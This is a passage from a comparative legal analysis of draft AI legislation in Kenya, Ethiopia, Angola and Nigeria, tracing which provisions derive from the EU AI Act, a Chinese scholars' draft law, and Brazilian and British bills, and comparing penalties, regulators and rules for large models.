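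The Bill's transparency rules are stricter than the EU's. Clause 28 requires providers or deployers of any AI system, even one in the minimal-risk tier, to disclose its nature, purpose and limitations, how far it automates decisions, and what they have done about bias. The provider of an email spam filter would have to explain how it ensures fairness, while the AI Act has no comparable rule for such a product. Providers of high-risk systems would also have to send the Commissioner annual reports, parts of which would become public.

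The register has a practical weakness because Clause 27 requires the Commissioner to keep it but does not require companies to register. The Commissioner could find systems through the annual reports, but only if providers recognised that their products were high-risk. Registers and sandboxes are weak evidence of copying, since the African Union recommends both.

### What Kenya added

Agriculture is the Bill's clearest addition to the high-risk areas listed in Annex III of the AI Act. A farming system could still be high-risk under the AI Act for another reason, such as being a safety component in machinery. There is no explanation for the addition in the Bill, but one plausible reason is that farming employs many Kenyans, so a faulty planting recommendation or pest warning could cost many families their income.

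Another possible reason is the role of Kenya's 47 county governments, which are responsible for much of agriculture and health care. The Senate represents the counties in parliament, and the Bill mentions them throughout. Counties would have to comply with the law, their AI systems would go on the public register, and their council would nominate two members of a committee advising the Commissioner. The AI Act also binds public bodies but leaves relations between national and local government to each EU country.

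Clause 33 of the Bill requires the provider or deployer of a system that is likely to affect employment to assess how many jobs it could displace and take measures such as retraining workers. A bank that replaced its call-centre staff with a chatbot would have to do this even if it had bought the chatbot from someone else. The Senate's digest mentions only providers, which would exclude the bank, but the Bill covers both. The AI Act treats many AI systems used to hire or manage workers as high-risk and requires employers to tell workers about them, but it does not require anyone to estimate job losses.

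Clause 32 goes further and requires designers and deployers to ensure that AI "enhances rather than replaces human capabilities". This would be hard to apply to a translation program, for example, which enhances the abilities of someone who speaks one language but also replaces some of a translator's work. The Cabinet Secretary would have to define "enhancement" in regulations.

The Bill also gives people more control over AI-generated versions of themselves. A high-risk system that generates or manipulates images, voices or likenesses would need the explicit consent of the person depicted and a clear label on its output. It would also be an offence to use AI to generate or distribute content with a person's likeness without their consent, if the content is likely to cause harm, misinformation, defamation or a breach of privacy. The AI Act generally requires disclosure of a deepfake but not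 consent, although its newest ban covers non-consensual intimate material. The Kenyan offence could apply to a person who shares a misleading video of a politician. The Bill leaves any exceptions for legitimate image manipulation to regulations.

### One Commissioner, based on Kenyan law

The Bill would give enforcement to an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, whereas the AI Act splits supervision between national authorities and the AI Office. The Commissioner could inspect premises, demand records, investigate complaints, issue orders, impose administrative fines and delegate powers to other regulators.

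Much of this office's design comes from Kenya's own Data Protection Act of 2019. The Public Service Commission would recruit the Commissioner through the same steps and deadlines as the Data Commissioner. The clause on the new office's budget refers to reserve funds for purposes that "the Data Commissioner may deem fit", so the drafters evidently copied the passage from the earlier Act and forgot to change the title. The evidence that they copied the regulator's structure from Kenyan law is therefore stronger than any evidence that they copied it from the EU.

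Oraro expects the new office's work to overlap with that of the Data Protection Commissioner and cybercrime agencies, and recommends a clear division of roles. According to a report cited by iAfrica, the Bill is among the continent's most comprehensive AI frameworks, but its credibility depends on the new office being properly funded from the first day.

The office's independence would be limited. The President could remove the Commissioner for reasons such as incompetence, after the Public Service Commission had investigated a complaint and the Cabinet Secretary had recommended removal. The Commissioner would also chair the committee that advises the Commissioner.

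### Fines and prison terms

Unlike the AI Act, which relies on fines, the Bill relies on criminal law. It would impose a fine of up to five million shillings (roughly $40,000), up to two years in prison, or both for using a prohibited system, skipping a required risk assessment, failing to assess the effect on jobs, or misusing someone's likeness. Failing to disclose required information or obstructing the Commissioner would carry a fine of up to one million shillings or up to six months in prison. Company directors could also be guilty if they knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence.

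The Kenyan fines would be trivial for a multinational company compared with the AI Act's, which can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. But the founder of a small Nairobi company would have much more to fear from prison than from a fine that grows with turnover. The figure of five million shillings also appears in Kenya's data-protection law, so it probably came from Kenyan law.

The penalties also have legal problems. Breaking the Commissioner's ethical guidelines would be a crime if it caused bias, discrimination or harm, although Oraro describes those guidelines as non-binding. The penalty clause refers to offences under section 34, but they are in section 35. A court might correct such an obvious mistake, but a defendant facing prison would have good reason to challenge it. Oraro nevertheless considers the punishments reasonable and proportionate.

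### No rules for general-purpose models

The Bill does not cover general-purpose models or systemic risk. It defines generative AI, but uses the term mainly to define synthetic media such as deepfakes. It has no computing threshold, no duty to test models for dangerous abilities, and no requirement to protect especially capable models from theft. Its rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity apply to high-risk systems in general.

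This gap is more striking in the definition of "provider", where the Kenyan bill closely follows the final AI Act but leaves out its two mentions of general-purpose models. Either the drafters removed the words, or they worked from a draft or foreign text that didn't contain them. Both explanations fit a bill concerned with jobs, discrimination and deepfakes.

The Cabinet Secretary could try to use the ban on systems that "pose severe threats" against a dangerous model. But the Bill has no lighter duties designed for such models, so a developer would face either a ban or the same high-risk rules as a company selling hiring software.

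### Why the Senate committee opposed the Bill

Ngugi (2026), in *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*, reported that the Bill went to the Senate's Standing Committee on Information, Communication and Technology after its first reading, and that the public had until 5 May to comment. Some critics had already objected to the Bill's approach. Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, argued that Kenya was choosing comparatively hard regulation while other countries were moving towards flexible principles. By August the Bill was awaiting its second reading, and its page on Mzalendo's legislation tracker, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), showed no recorded vote.

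The committee came out against the Bill in October. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the committee considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young sector. It feared that large fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of the market. Many of them are start-ups with little capital that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education.

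Ngugi's account of the Bill calls for some caution because it mentions an AI Authority and fines based on annual turnover, neither of which is in the text. The text does include the prison terms and the fines of up to five million shillings.

The committee's second reason for recommending that the Senate not proceed was that AI legislation should wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. Kenya already has a national strategy, but by September the government was also moving towards a separate AI policy, Kimaiyo reports in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*. A committee recommendation does not bind the Senate. Even if senators revived the Bill, it would still need the approval of the National Assembly and the President.

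It is unclear whether the committee was objecting to EU rules. The prison terms, which made the Bill look especially harsh, have no counterpart in the AI Act. Some of the compliance work comes from the EU's high-risk model, but the Bill extended it to more systems and companies. Practitioners had also called the 2023 licensing bill punitive and badly timed, although it followed a different model. Kenyan resistance to AI legislation therefore seems to come more from fear of burdening a small industry than from opposition to Europe.

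Timing partly supports the committee's caution. The Bill has no phased timetable like the AI Act's, and the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027. If Kenya had passed the Bill in 2026 and issued the regulations quickly, Kenyan start-ups could have faced these kinds of duties before companies in the EU did.

### Ethiopia's AI policy

Ethiopia began with a National AI Policy, which the Council of Ministers approved on 27 June 2024. The goal is to make the country an African centre of excellence in AI development by 2035. The policy covers skills, data, digital infrastructure and research as well as ethics, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It describes itself as a "foundational document" for later legislation.

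The policy already contained ideas found in EU texts. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Ethiopia's emerging AI in criminal justice* (2026) reports that the policy takes a risk-based approach, requires impact assessments for high-risk uses, and adopts the principles "lawful, ethical, robust". The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines use the same three words, in the same order, to define trustworthy AI. If the policy itself uses these words, they are a better sign of European influence than the common phrase "risk-based", but they would point to the EU's voluntary guidelines rather than the AI Act.

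### Ethiopia's draft law

The Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute, a government body, has drafted an AI Development and Regulation Proclamation (a proclamation is an act of parliament in Ethiopia). The main public account of the draft is in *Strategy as Governance* by Yilma and Wodajo (2025), who hold a copy dated August 2025 and describe it as "largely similar in approach" to the AI Act. By their account, Articles 5 to 8 set out risk-based rules that prohibit some AI systems, Article 11 defines the institute's powers as regulator, and Article 14 contains criminal sanctions.

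This is evidence that the draft follows the EU's general method, but not that it copies particular provisions. Yilma and Wodajo do not list the prohibited systems, quote the definitions or say whether the draft covers general-purpose models. Without those details, the draft cannot be tested for the similarities in wording and structure that show borrowing in Kenya's Bill. Yilma and Mutung'u's article describes the draft in the same general terms, but it is not independent confirmation because Yilma co-wrote both. The only specific feature that clearly differs from the AI Act is the draft's criminal sanctions, which Kenya's Bill also includes.

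The draft's progress is also uncertain. Yilma and Mutung'u wrote in June 2026 that Ethiopia had "tabled" it, which would normally mean it had reached parliament. As of July, the Blavatnik School counted only the 2024 policy as AI regulation. In September the Council of Ministers sent parliament bills on subjects including data governance, electricity and defence, but the Ethiopian News Agency's summary of them does not include an AI law.

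The choice of regulator could matter as much as the risk tiers. Ethiopia's draft law would have the country's AI institute enforce its rules. Under a 2022 regulation, the institute already develops and sells AI products, writes AI policy and legislation, helps the police with AI-enabled crime and regulates private research. It worked with the Federal Supreme Court on a system that transcribes hearings, and with the federal police on an app for reporting crimes. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, which the institute would struggle to do when judging its own systems or those of its competitors.

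## Angola's draft AI law

Angola's draft AI law sets stricter rules for large AI models than Kenya's Bill or the African Union's strategy does. It matches a 2024 proposal by Chinese legal scholars much more closely than it matches the EU's AI Act, although commentators link the draft to the EU and the OECD.

As of December 2026, the law is still a draft and does not appear to have reached parliament. At the launch of a UNESCO-backed report on 30 June, the consultant Vicente Lopes said Angola had no governing document for AI but that a law was on its way, according to allAfrica's *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026). The draft probably dates from late 2025, so the UNESCO report came too late to shape its first version. Oloyede and Adaramola's *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence* gives the most detailed public account of the draft's contents.

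The draft applies to anyone who develops, supplies or uses AI in Angola. It also applies to activities abroad that affect Angola's public interests or the rights of people and companies domiciled in the country. It exempts personal or family use and scientific research on AI.

iAfrica describes the foreign reach in terms of Angolan citizens and gives the example of one in Lisbon using a model trained in California. Under the wording that Oloyede and Adaramola quote, an Angolan who had settled in Lisbon would fall outside the law, because it depends on domicile and not citizenship. iAfrica also considers the draft's reach wider than the AI Act's. The difference is smaller than that, since the Act also covers companies outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it.

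Angola might struggle to enforce this clause. The regulator could close a company's premises or suspend its licences, but a foreign company that serves Angolans online may have neither in the country. iAfrica argues that technology firms cannot easily dismiss a market of 36 million people.

### Duties, sector rules and rights

The draft distinguishes developers, who build AI systems, from providers, who supply them to users. Under the AI Act, a provider usually does both. Before supplying any product, developers and providers must assess its risks, including possible bias and effects on the public interest, and the quality of its safeguards. They must also keep logs, watch for vulnerabilities and report significant incidents. The AI Act reserves most such duties for high-risk systems, while the Angolan draft would require a risk assessment even for simple photo-sorting software.

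The draft requires developers and providers to put invisible identifiers, such as digital watermarks, in AI-generated content so that it can be traced to its source. Providers must also add visible labels to content that might confuse the public, such as realistic images. Article 50 of the AI Act has similar rules. The draft goes further by requiring providers to prevent their systems from generating illegal or false information. No provider of a current chatbot could fully meet that duty, because language models still make factual errors.

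Several sectors have their own rules:

- Public bodies may use an AI system's decision only as a "reference", which implies that an official must make the final decision.
- Courts may use AI to assist with decisions but not to make them.
- Medical AI services need the appropriate licences, and doctors may treat the output only as a reference.
- News organisations that use AI must ensure that their content is accurate and label it visibly.

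A judge could therefore use AI to summarise a case file but not to set the sentence. The rule would be harder to apply to an official who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day with little thought, because the official would still formally make each decision.

The draft also gives people the right to an explanation of any AI decision that affects them. They may reject a decision made only by AI or ask for a new one with human participation. Employers may not discipline or dismiss workers based solely on AI output.

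Another chapter promotes the domestic industry through computing infrastructure, public datasets and open-source software. Its most controversial rule lets developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment. The developer must identify the source, and the use must differ from the material's original purpose and not unreasonably harm the owner. Oloyede and Adaramola expect disputes over what counts as unreasonable harm. iAfrica warns that companies might be unable to export models trained this way to countries with stricter copyright rules.

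### The resemblance to a Chinese draft

In March 2024 seven Chinese experts, mostly law professors, published a proposed AI law for China, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, released an English translation that May. The proposal predates the Angolan draft by more than a year, so Angola's drafters could have copied from it.

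| Subject | Angola's draft | Chinese scholars' draft | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Seven, from scientific and technological ethics to human intervention | The same seven subjects in the same order (Articles 3–9) | A different set of seven, in a non-binding recital |
| Quality of training data | Truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | The same four qualities in the same order (Article 45) | Relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, for high-risk systems |
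| Copyrighted training data | Free use under the conditions described above | The same conditions (Article 24) | Model providers need a policy for complying with EU copyright law |
| Rights in AI-generated works | Belong to the user unless the user and provider agree otherwise | The same (Article 36) | No rule |
| Strictest category | "Critical AI", with three main types | "Critical AI", with the same three types in the same order (Article 50) | High-risk systems; separate rules for models with systemic risk |
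| Registration | Within seven working days of designation | Within seven working days of notice (Article 53) | Before sale or first use, for many high-risk systems |
| Regular assessment | At least once a year for Critical AI | At least once a year for Critical AI (Article 54) | Continuous risk management for high-risk systems |
| Company changes | Providers and developers of Critical AI report mergers and dissolutions | The same (Article 57) | No such duty |
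| Special regimes | Public bodies, courts, news, medicine, biometrics, self-driving vehicles, general-purpose AI | The same seven in the same order, plus social-media bots and social credit (Articles 69–77) | No comparable chapter |

Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have independently chosen the same principles, categories, deadline and sector rules, in largely the same order. Some of these matches would mean little on their own, since many laws require yearly reports and seven working days is an ordinary deadline.

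Both drafts also provide for a committee of experts and a coordination mechanism that writes the national AI strategy and rules for data labelling. Both include a provision on "diversified coordination" with industry and researchers, and a commitment to "inclusive" and prudent supervision, a stock phrase in Chinese regulatory policy.

This comparison uses English translations of the Portuguese and Chinese texts, so similarities in the order of provisions, the numbers and the legal conditions are better evidence of copying than identical wording. None of the OECD, UNESCO or Council of Europe texts contains this combination of rules, which makes a common international source unlikely. Angola's drafters probably worked from the scholars' draft or from another text based on it, and they may also have consulted other Chinese sources. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) contrast the scholars' flexible,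 tiered system with another Chinese proposal, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, which they describe as centralised and precautionary.

Oloyede and Adaramola write that the OECD's principles and the AI Act's risk-based approach heavily influenced the structure of the Angolan draft, and iAfrica also mentions the AI Act's influence. Neither names China as an influence. The draft does cover OECD themes such as transparency, security and accountability, but it arranges them under the Chinese headings, and its main risk category comes with Chinese procedures. Oloyede and Adaramola's review does not describe the AI Act's four tiers or its conformity assessment.

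The EU may still have influenced the draft indirectly. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in the same month that the Chinese scholars published their proposal, and the right to reject a fully automated decision resembles older European data-protection law. The review's examples of Critical AI (recruitment, justice and social services) may also reflect some direct influence, since all three overlap with Annex III of the AI Act and are absent from the matching Chinese article. But the reviewers may have added the examples themselves.

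It is not known how the proposal reached Angola. Zhang Linghan, one of its leading authors, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that it showed China's "wisdom in AI governance at the international level". That is evidence of international ambition but not of Chinese involvement in the Angolan draft, whose drafters could have read the proposal's English translation online.

The Chinese model was also untested. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* as proposed but not enacted, so Angola had no record of how the registration system or training-data exception worked in practice.

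### Critical AI and the largest models

The strictest part of the Angolan draft applies to three types of Critical AI. The first is AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as energy and finance, and the second is AI that significantly affects people's life, liberty or dignity. The third is foundation models (large models on which others build products) that exceed thresholds for measures such as computing power or number of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training.

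Oloyede and Adaramola give no figure for either threshold. The matching Chinese article refers only to "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use, but the AI Act sets a figure of 10²⁵ operations. Angola's figures would probably come later, because the coordination mechanism would write the detailed rules on Critical AI.

Until then, no one can say which models the clause would cover. A threshold as high as the EU's would mainly affect foreign companies, and the draft is meant to apply to companies outside Angola. A much lower threshold could affect African developers that train modest models for local languages. If Angola also adopted China's scale-of-use criterion, the regulator could designate a model because many Angolans relied on it, even if training it had taken little computing power.

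The treatment of open models could matter even more. The Chinese draft exempts free and open-source AI, but the two exemptions that Oloyede and Adaramola list for Angola do not include it. A developer that published a large model for anyone to download could therefore have to register it and assess it every year.

Developers and providers of Critical AI must:

- set up an internal safety-management structure and appoint someone responsible for AI protection
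- register on a national platform within seven working days of designation
- carry out a thorough security risk assessment at least once a year and report the results
- have an emergency plan for security incidents
- report mergers, dissolutions and similar changes

The registration deadline is counted from the date a model is designated as critical, so someone must first identify it as such. In the Chinese draft, the authorities do this. The AI Act instead requires companies to notify the Commission when their models meet the threshold. An Angolan regulator would struggle to apply a computing threshold to foreign models because developers often keep their training details secret.

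A separate rule requires developers of large general-purpose models to make them secure and reliable, assess them regularly and report the results. The review mentions no numerical threshold for this rule, so it could apply to models too small to count as Critical AI. The equivalent Chinese article also requires "value alignment", meaning technical work to make a model act in line with human values. Oloyede and Adaramola do not mention such a requirement in the Angolan draft.

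These duties resemble the AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk. But the review does not mention the adversarial testing that the Act requires, or specific dangers like those in the EU's Code of Practice. The general risk assessment covers bias, the public interest and safeguards, so a developer might be able to complete it without testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon. The draft would give Angola a legal basis for supervising the most capable models, but officials would still have to decide which risks to look for.

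The review also says that the coordination mechanism would establish "systemic risk management". The phrase is weak evidence that the draft borrowed from the AI Act, because the corresponding Chinese article is about managing AI risks in general.

### Insurance, liability and prison terms

The Angolan draft is harsher than its probable Chinese model in several ways. The Chinese draft encourages developers and providers to buy suitable insurance, including cybersecurity and third-party liability cover. The Angolan draft names the same two kinds but makes insurance compulsory. The AI Act has no insurance requirement. Oloyede and Adaramola see the rule as a practical way to ensure that victims are compensated, though it would work only if insurers sold suitable policies that small companies could afford.

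Angola also adopts strict liability, which means developers and providers must pay for harm their AI causes even if they were not at fault. They are jointly liable, so a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic tool could claim the full amount from either the company that built the tool or the one that supplied it.

Under the Chinese draft, a provider is generally liable only if it failed to meet its legal duties. For Critical AI, the provider must prove that it was not at fault. The AI Act does not deal with compensation. EU product-liability law imposes liability without fault, including for software, but the victim generally must show that the product was defective.

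Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a victim normally still has to prove that the AI caused the harm. That could be difficult for the patient if a doctor had also examined the scan. Oloyede and Adaramola may therefore be too optimistic when they write that strict liability would spare victims the near-impossible task of proving how a complex AI system failed.

Fines for grave infractions, such as failing to register Critical AI, can reach 7,500 times the national minimum wage for individuals and 15,000 times for companies. The Chinese draft allows fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Angola's use of the minimum wage probably reflects local practice. The cybersecurity law that parliament approved in August 2026 also sets fines this way, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). Such fines rise with the minimum wage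 but not with the size of the company, so they would deter a multinational less than a percentage of its turnover would.

The draft also provides for prison terms of one to 12 years for people who intentionally use AI to:

- violate privacy and fundamental rights
- promote discrimination or incite hatred
- seriously damage national security or the democratic process
- facilitate crimes against the state, such as espionage or terrorism

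Neither the AI Act nor the Chinese draft sets prison terms. According to a guide by the law firm CMS, Angola's Criminal Code already has the same range of one to 12 years for damaging computer data, so the drafters may have taken it from there. The offence of damaging the democratic process could be broad. Depending on its wording, prosecutors might try to use it against someone who made an AI-generated video mocking a candidate.

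### The data-protection amendment

The EU's influence is much clearer in a separate proposal to amend Angola's 2011 data-protection law. The data-protection agency held a public consultation on its draft from 17 March to 17 April 2025, CMS reports. The draft includes a chapter on how AI systems process personal data, with three bans that resemble the first three in Article 5 of the AI Act.

| Practice | Angola's amendment | AI Act, Article 5 |
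|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Bans using AI to induce harmful behaviour that compromises privacy | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm |
| Vulnerable groups | Bans targeting vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability, to obtain personal data | Bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm |
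| Social scoring | Bans classifying people by social behaviour or personality, particularly when this leads to illegitimate, harmful or discriminatory treatment | Bans such classification when it leads to unjustified or unrelated unfavourable treatment |

The similar subjects and order suggest that the drafters used the AI Act, which is available in Portuguese. UNESCO also opposes social scoring, but its Recommendation does not contain this set of three bans. Brazil's AI bill, also in Portuguese, has comparable bans, so EU wording may have reached Angola through Brazil.

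Angola's first two bans are narrower than the EU's because they cover only privacy and personal data. A gambling app that used AI to encourage a teenager to bet might fall outside the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups if it did not seek the teenager's data. Oloyede and Adaramola mention no equivalent of the AI Act's other bans, such as those on emotion recognition at work and untargeted scraping of facial images.

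The amendment would ban AI-based social credit scoring, while the Chinese scholars' draft allows it if it does not infringe people's rights, including equal access to public services. The review lists no similar permission in Angola's AI draft. Another EU-like rule requires operators to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, as Article 50 of the AI Act does.

Ungovr's *Angola*, a page on a website that tracks AI law, reports that parliament had not enacted the amendment by May 2026, and Lopes described the revision as still under way at the end of June. In the same month, allAfrica's *Angola* (2026) reports, parliament rejected a different data-protection amendment, proposed by the opposition party UNITA, on electoral data.

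The amendment might be easier to enforce than the AI law because Angola already has a data-protection agency. Ungovr reports that the agency fined several companies a total of about $300,000 in 2024. The AI law would need a new authority, and the two bodies would often oversee the same systems. Under the amendment, for example, a bank that used AI to refuse loans would need the applicant's consent to a fully automated decision. The AI law would also require the bank to explain the decision and reconsider it with a person involved if the applicant asked.

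## Nigeria, Morocco and Egypt

As of December 2026, none of the three countries appears to have a general AI law in force. Nigerian legislators are considering a chapter on AI within a wider bill on digital business and government, and Morocco has drafted a similarly broad digital law. Egypt began with strategies, an ethics charter and guidelines, and may legislate later.

| Country | Text | Status |
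|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | National AI Strategy 2025–2029 | Published in September 2025; not binding |
| Nigeria | National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill | Before the National Assembly in July 2026; apparently not yet law |
| Nigeria | Separate AI bills, including SB 731, HB 1810 and HB 2567 | Before the National Assembly in July 2026 |
| Morocco | "Digital X.0" framework law | Government draft; still under consideration in June 2026 |
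| Egypt | National AI Strategy 2025–2030, the second edition | Current government policy; not binding |
| Egypt | Charter for Responsible AI and national guidelines | Published; not binding |
| Egypt | AI law | Under consideration in June 2026 |

### Nigeria's national strategy

Nigeria released a draft AI strategy in August 2024 and the final version, the communications ministry's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), in September 2025. The final strategy contains 34 measures and aims to give 70% of young workers basic AI skills, according to *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026).

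According to Buza and Taha, the strategy refers to UNESCO's Recommendation, the US AI Risk Management Framework, and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI that 28 countries and the EU signed in Britain in 2023. Their list does not include the AI Act. The US framework is voluntary guidance that helps an organisation identify, measure and manage the risks of its own systems. It has no legal tiers or banned uses, so Nigerian plans for "risk management" are not evidence of EU influence.

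The list of contributors is also evidence against EU influence. Its 151 entries include staff of UNESCO, UNDP, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, and one person from the Rwandan centre that supported Rwanda's AI policy, but nobody from an EU institution. *Making AI Accountable* (2026), a review by the law firm SSKOHN, says that the strategy draws on international norms on ethical AI, inclusion and development. The review is not fully independent, because one of the firm's lawyers is on the list.

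The 2024 draft strategy proposed national AI principles, a regulatory body, a risk-management framework and an ethics commission, according to Digital Watch's *Nigirian National AI Strategy (NAIS) 2024*. Glory Chidera Madueke's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (allAfrica, 2026) notes that the strategy calls for an independent regulator that can review AI deployments. The bill that would put these ideas into law would give the role to a less independent body.

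### The AI chapter of Nigeria's digital economy bill

The communications ministry proposed the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill in 2024. Most of it deals with electronic contracts, digital signatures and online public services. Its progress through parliament is unclear. Buza and Taha record only a first reading in both chambers, in July 2024. In July 2026, Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's committee on technology and cybersecurity, said it was in its third reading and would become law within weeks, according to ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). The bill does not appear to have received presidential assent since.

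The bill's text is also changing. The Nigerian National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025) runs to 58 pages and sets no risk categories. Salisu described a 78-page document that sorts AI systems into "about four or five" categories. Legislators may therefore have added risk tiers in 2026, although he attributed that year's amendments to the UN Convention against Cybercrime, not to any AI law.

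The 2025 version regulates "artificial intelligence agents", which it defines as any person or public body that develops, sells, deploys or operates an AI system for use in Nigeria, including from abroad. The AI Act gives providers and deployers different duties, whereas the Nigerian bill puts both in one category. A Lagos bank and the American company that built its chatbot would both be "agents". However, the bill adjusts each agent's duties to the system's risk and stage of development, and to the agent's technical and economic capacity.

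All agents must manage risks, explain what their systems do, check for discriminatory results, keep records that an auditor could use, and allow human intervention where a system seriously threatens people's rights. The AI Act's high-risk chapter also covers these subjects, but the Nigerian duties are much shorter and apply to some degree to every AI system.

Under Section 65, the regulator "may" classify AI by risk, with the minister's approval. The section lists eight factors to consider, such as the system's purpose, the severity of possible harm and whether the effects are reversible. There is no list of banned or high-risk uses. Until the regulator acts, an agent would have to judge for itself how much risk management a credit-scoring program needs.

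Press reports have described a stricter bill. MEA Tech Watch's *Nigeria leading the way on AI regulation in Africa*, which relies on Bloomberg, lists finance, public administration, automated decisions and surveillance as high-risk areas, and says developers would have to submit impact assessments every year. Neither rule is in the 2025 version of the bill. Agents must carry out impact assessments in proportion to the risk, but the bill sets no timetable or required contents. The annual "system impact assessment report" in section 69 is a government publication about compliance and the effects of AI across the economy. It is much closer to a policy review than to the fundamental-rights assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act.

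The regulator would be the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which already oversees government technology projects. It could demand documents, inspect companies, accredit independent auditors, order corrections and suspend systems that pose serious or imminent risks. It could also write binding rules and expand the bill's ethical principles. Section 82 requires NITDA to follow the minister's general policy directions, so it would not be the independent regulator that the strategy promised. The minister would control both how AI is promoted and which risk categories are approved.

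### Where the Nigerian wording comes from

The AI chapter does not cite any foreign law. A comparison of its wording suggests that the drafters combined several sources.

| Part of the 2025 bill | Closest match |
|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | A Brazilian bill of 2021, which had borrowed part of its definition from the Commission's AI Act proposal |
| Ethical principles | The five principles in a British bill of 2023, with human oversight and compliance with the law added |
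| NITDA's functions | The same British bill, in several places almost word for word |
| Factors for classifying risk | Article 7 of the AI Act, in substance |
| Enforcement orders and maximum penalty | Nigeria's own Data Protection Act |

The definition contains the best evidence of EU influence. It lists techniques that an AI system may use: machine learning, "including supervised, unsupervised, and reinforcement learning"; systems based on knowledge and logic; and statistical, Bayesian and optimisation methods. The Commission's 2021 proposal had the same three groups in the same order, in an annex that the EU later dropped. The OECD and Council of Europe definitions have no such list. UNESCO's Recommendation names some of the same techniques but sorts them into two groups, machine learning and machine reasoning. The Nigerian definition adds a fourth group for generative AI.

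The rest of the definition suggests that the EU's list seems to have reached Nigeria through Brazil, after the EU itself had abandoned it. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed an AI bill, PL 21/2020, in September 2021, five months after the Commission's proposal. The bill described systems that process data to perceive, interpret and interact with their environment, and that make predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. The Nigerian definition has all these elements. The Brazilian bill also used the term "artificial intelligence agents" for developers and operators.

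NITDA's functions come from a British bill. Lord Holmes introduced the private member's bill in the House of Lords in November 2023 to create an AI authority. The authority would have assessed risks across the economy, accredited auditors, supported "testbeds and sandbox initiatives", and conducted "horizon-scanning, including by consulting the AI industry". The Nigerian bill gives NITDA these four tasks in nearly the same words. The British bill lapsed in 2024, but Nigeria may still enact these provisions.

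The link to Article 7 of the AI Act is weaker. That article sets out what the Commission must consider when it adds high-risk uses to Annex III. Six of Nigeria's eight factors have a counterpart there, including the extent of use, the autonomy of the system and the vulnerability of the people affected. But the wording differs, and any sensible list of risk factors would include some of these. If the drafters did use Article 7, they adopted the EU's method for updating its list of high-risk uses but not the list itself.

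On the five criteria for copying, the dates fit and some wording is shared, but the structure differs, the drafters cite no EU text, and most of the chapter has a likelier source than the AI Act. The bill has no conformity assessment, no register of high-risk systems and no separate rules for providers. This is selective borrowing, the kind Crum's theory predicts, and at least one EU passage came through another source.

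Such borrowing may become harder to trace. Madueke reports that NITDA plans to use generative AI for preliminary drafts of regulatory texts. A language model could reproduce phrases from well-known foreign laws without any official deciding to copy them.

### Nigeria's penalties compared with the AI Act's

The maximum penalty in the Nigerian bill is ₦10 million (about $7,300) or 2% of the company's annual gross revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. The AI Act's maximum for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, rising to €35 million or 7% for a banned practice. The bill has only one maximum because it bans no practices.

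The difference is largest for multinationals. If a company has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion and earns €50 million of it in Nigeria, NITDA could fine it up to €1 million. Under the AI Act, the maximum would be €300 million for most breaches and €700 million for a banned practice.

A very small company could be fined a larger share of its revenue under the Nigerian bill than under the AI Act. The AI Act limits fines for small firms to the lower of two figures, so a start-up would pay at most 3% of its turnover for most breaches. The Nigerian bill applies the higher figure to everyone, so a start-up with annual revenue of ₦20 million could be fined ₦10 million, half its revenue.

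NITDA could also order a company to compensate victims or give up the profits from a violation. These orders, and the formula of ₦10 million or 2%, follow the Data Protection Act. Another clause makes AI agents liable for "material and moral damages", a phrase more typical of Brazilian law than of Nigeria's common-law tradition. The AI chapter contains no prison terms, unlike Kenya's Bill and Angola's draft.

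### Large models in Nigerian policy

The bill's definition of AI includes large language models, but no section gives their developers special duties. The bill sets no computing threshold, requires no testing for dangerous abilities and has no rule on protecting models from theft. A company offering a powerful general-purpose model would have the same basic duties as one offering an app that identifies crop diseases. NITDA could write stricter rules for large models under its general powers, but is not required to.

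Nigeria has gone further in diplomacy. Besides the Bletchley Declaration, it joined the declaration adopted at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Buza and Taha, its signatories committed to developing shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI systems helping with biological or chemical weapons or evading human oversight. These are frontier risks in the strict sense, so Nigerian officials have dealt with the subject, but the digital economy bill does not write the commitment into domestic law.

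### Nigeria's other AI bills and existing rules

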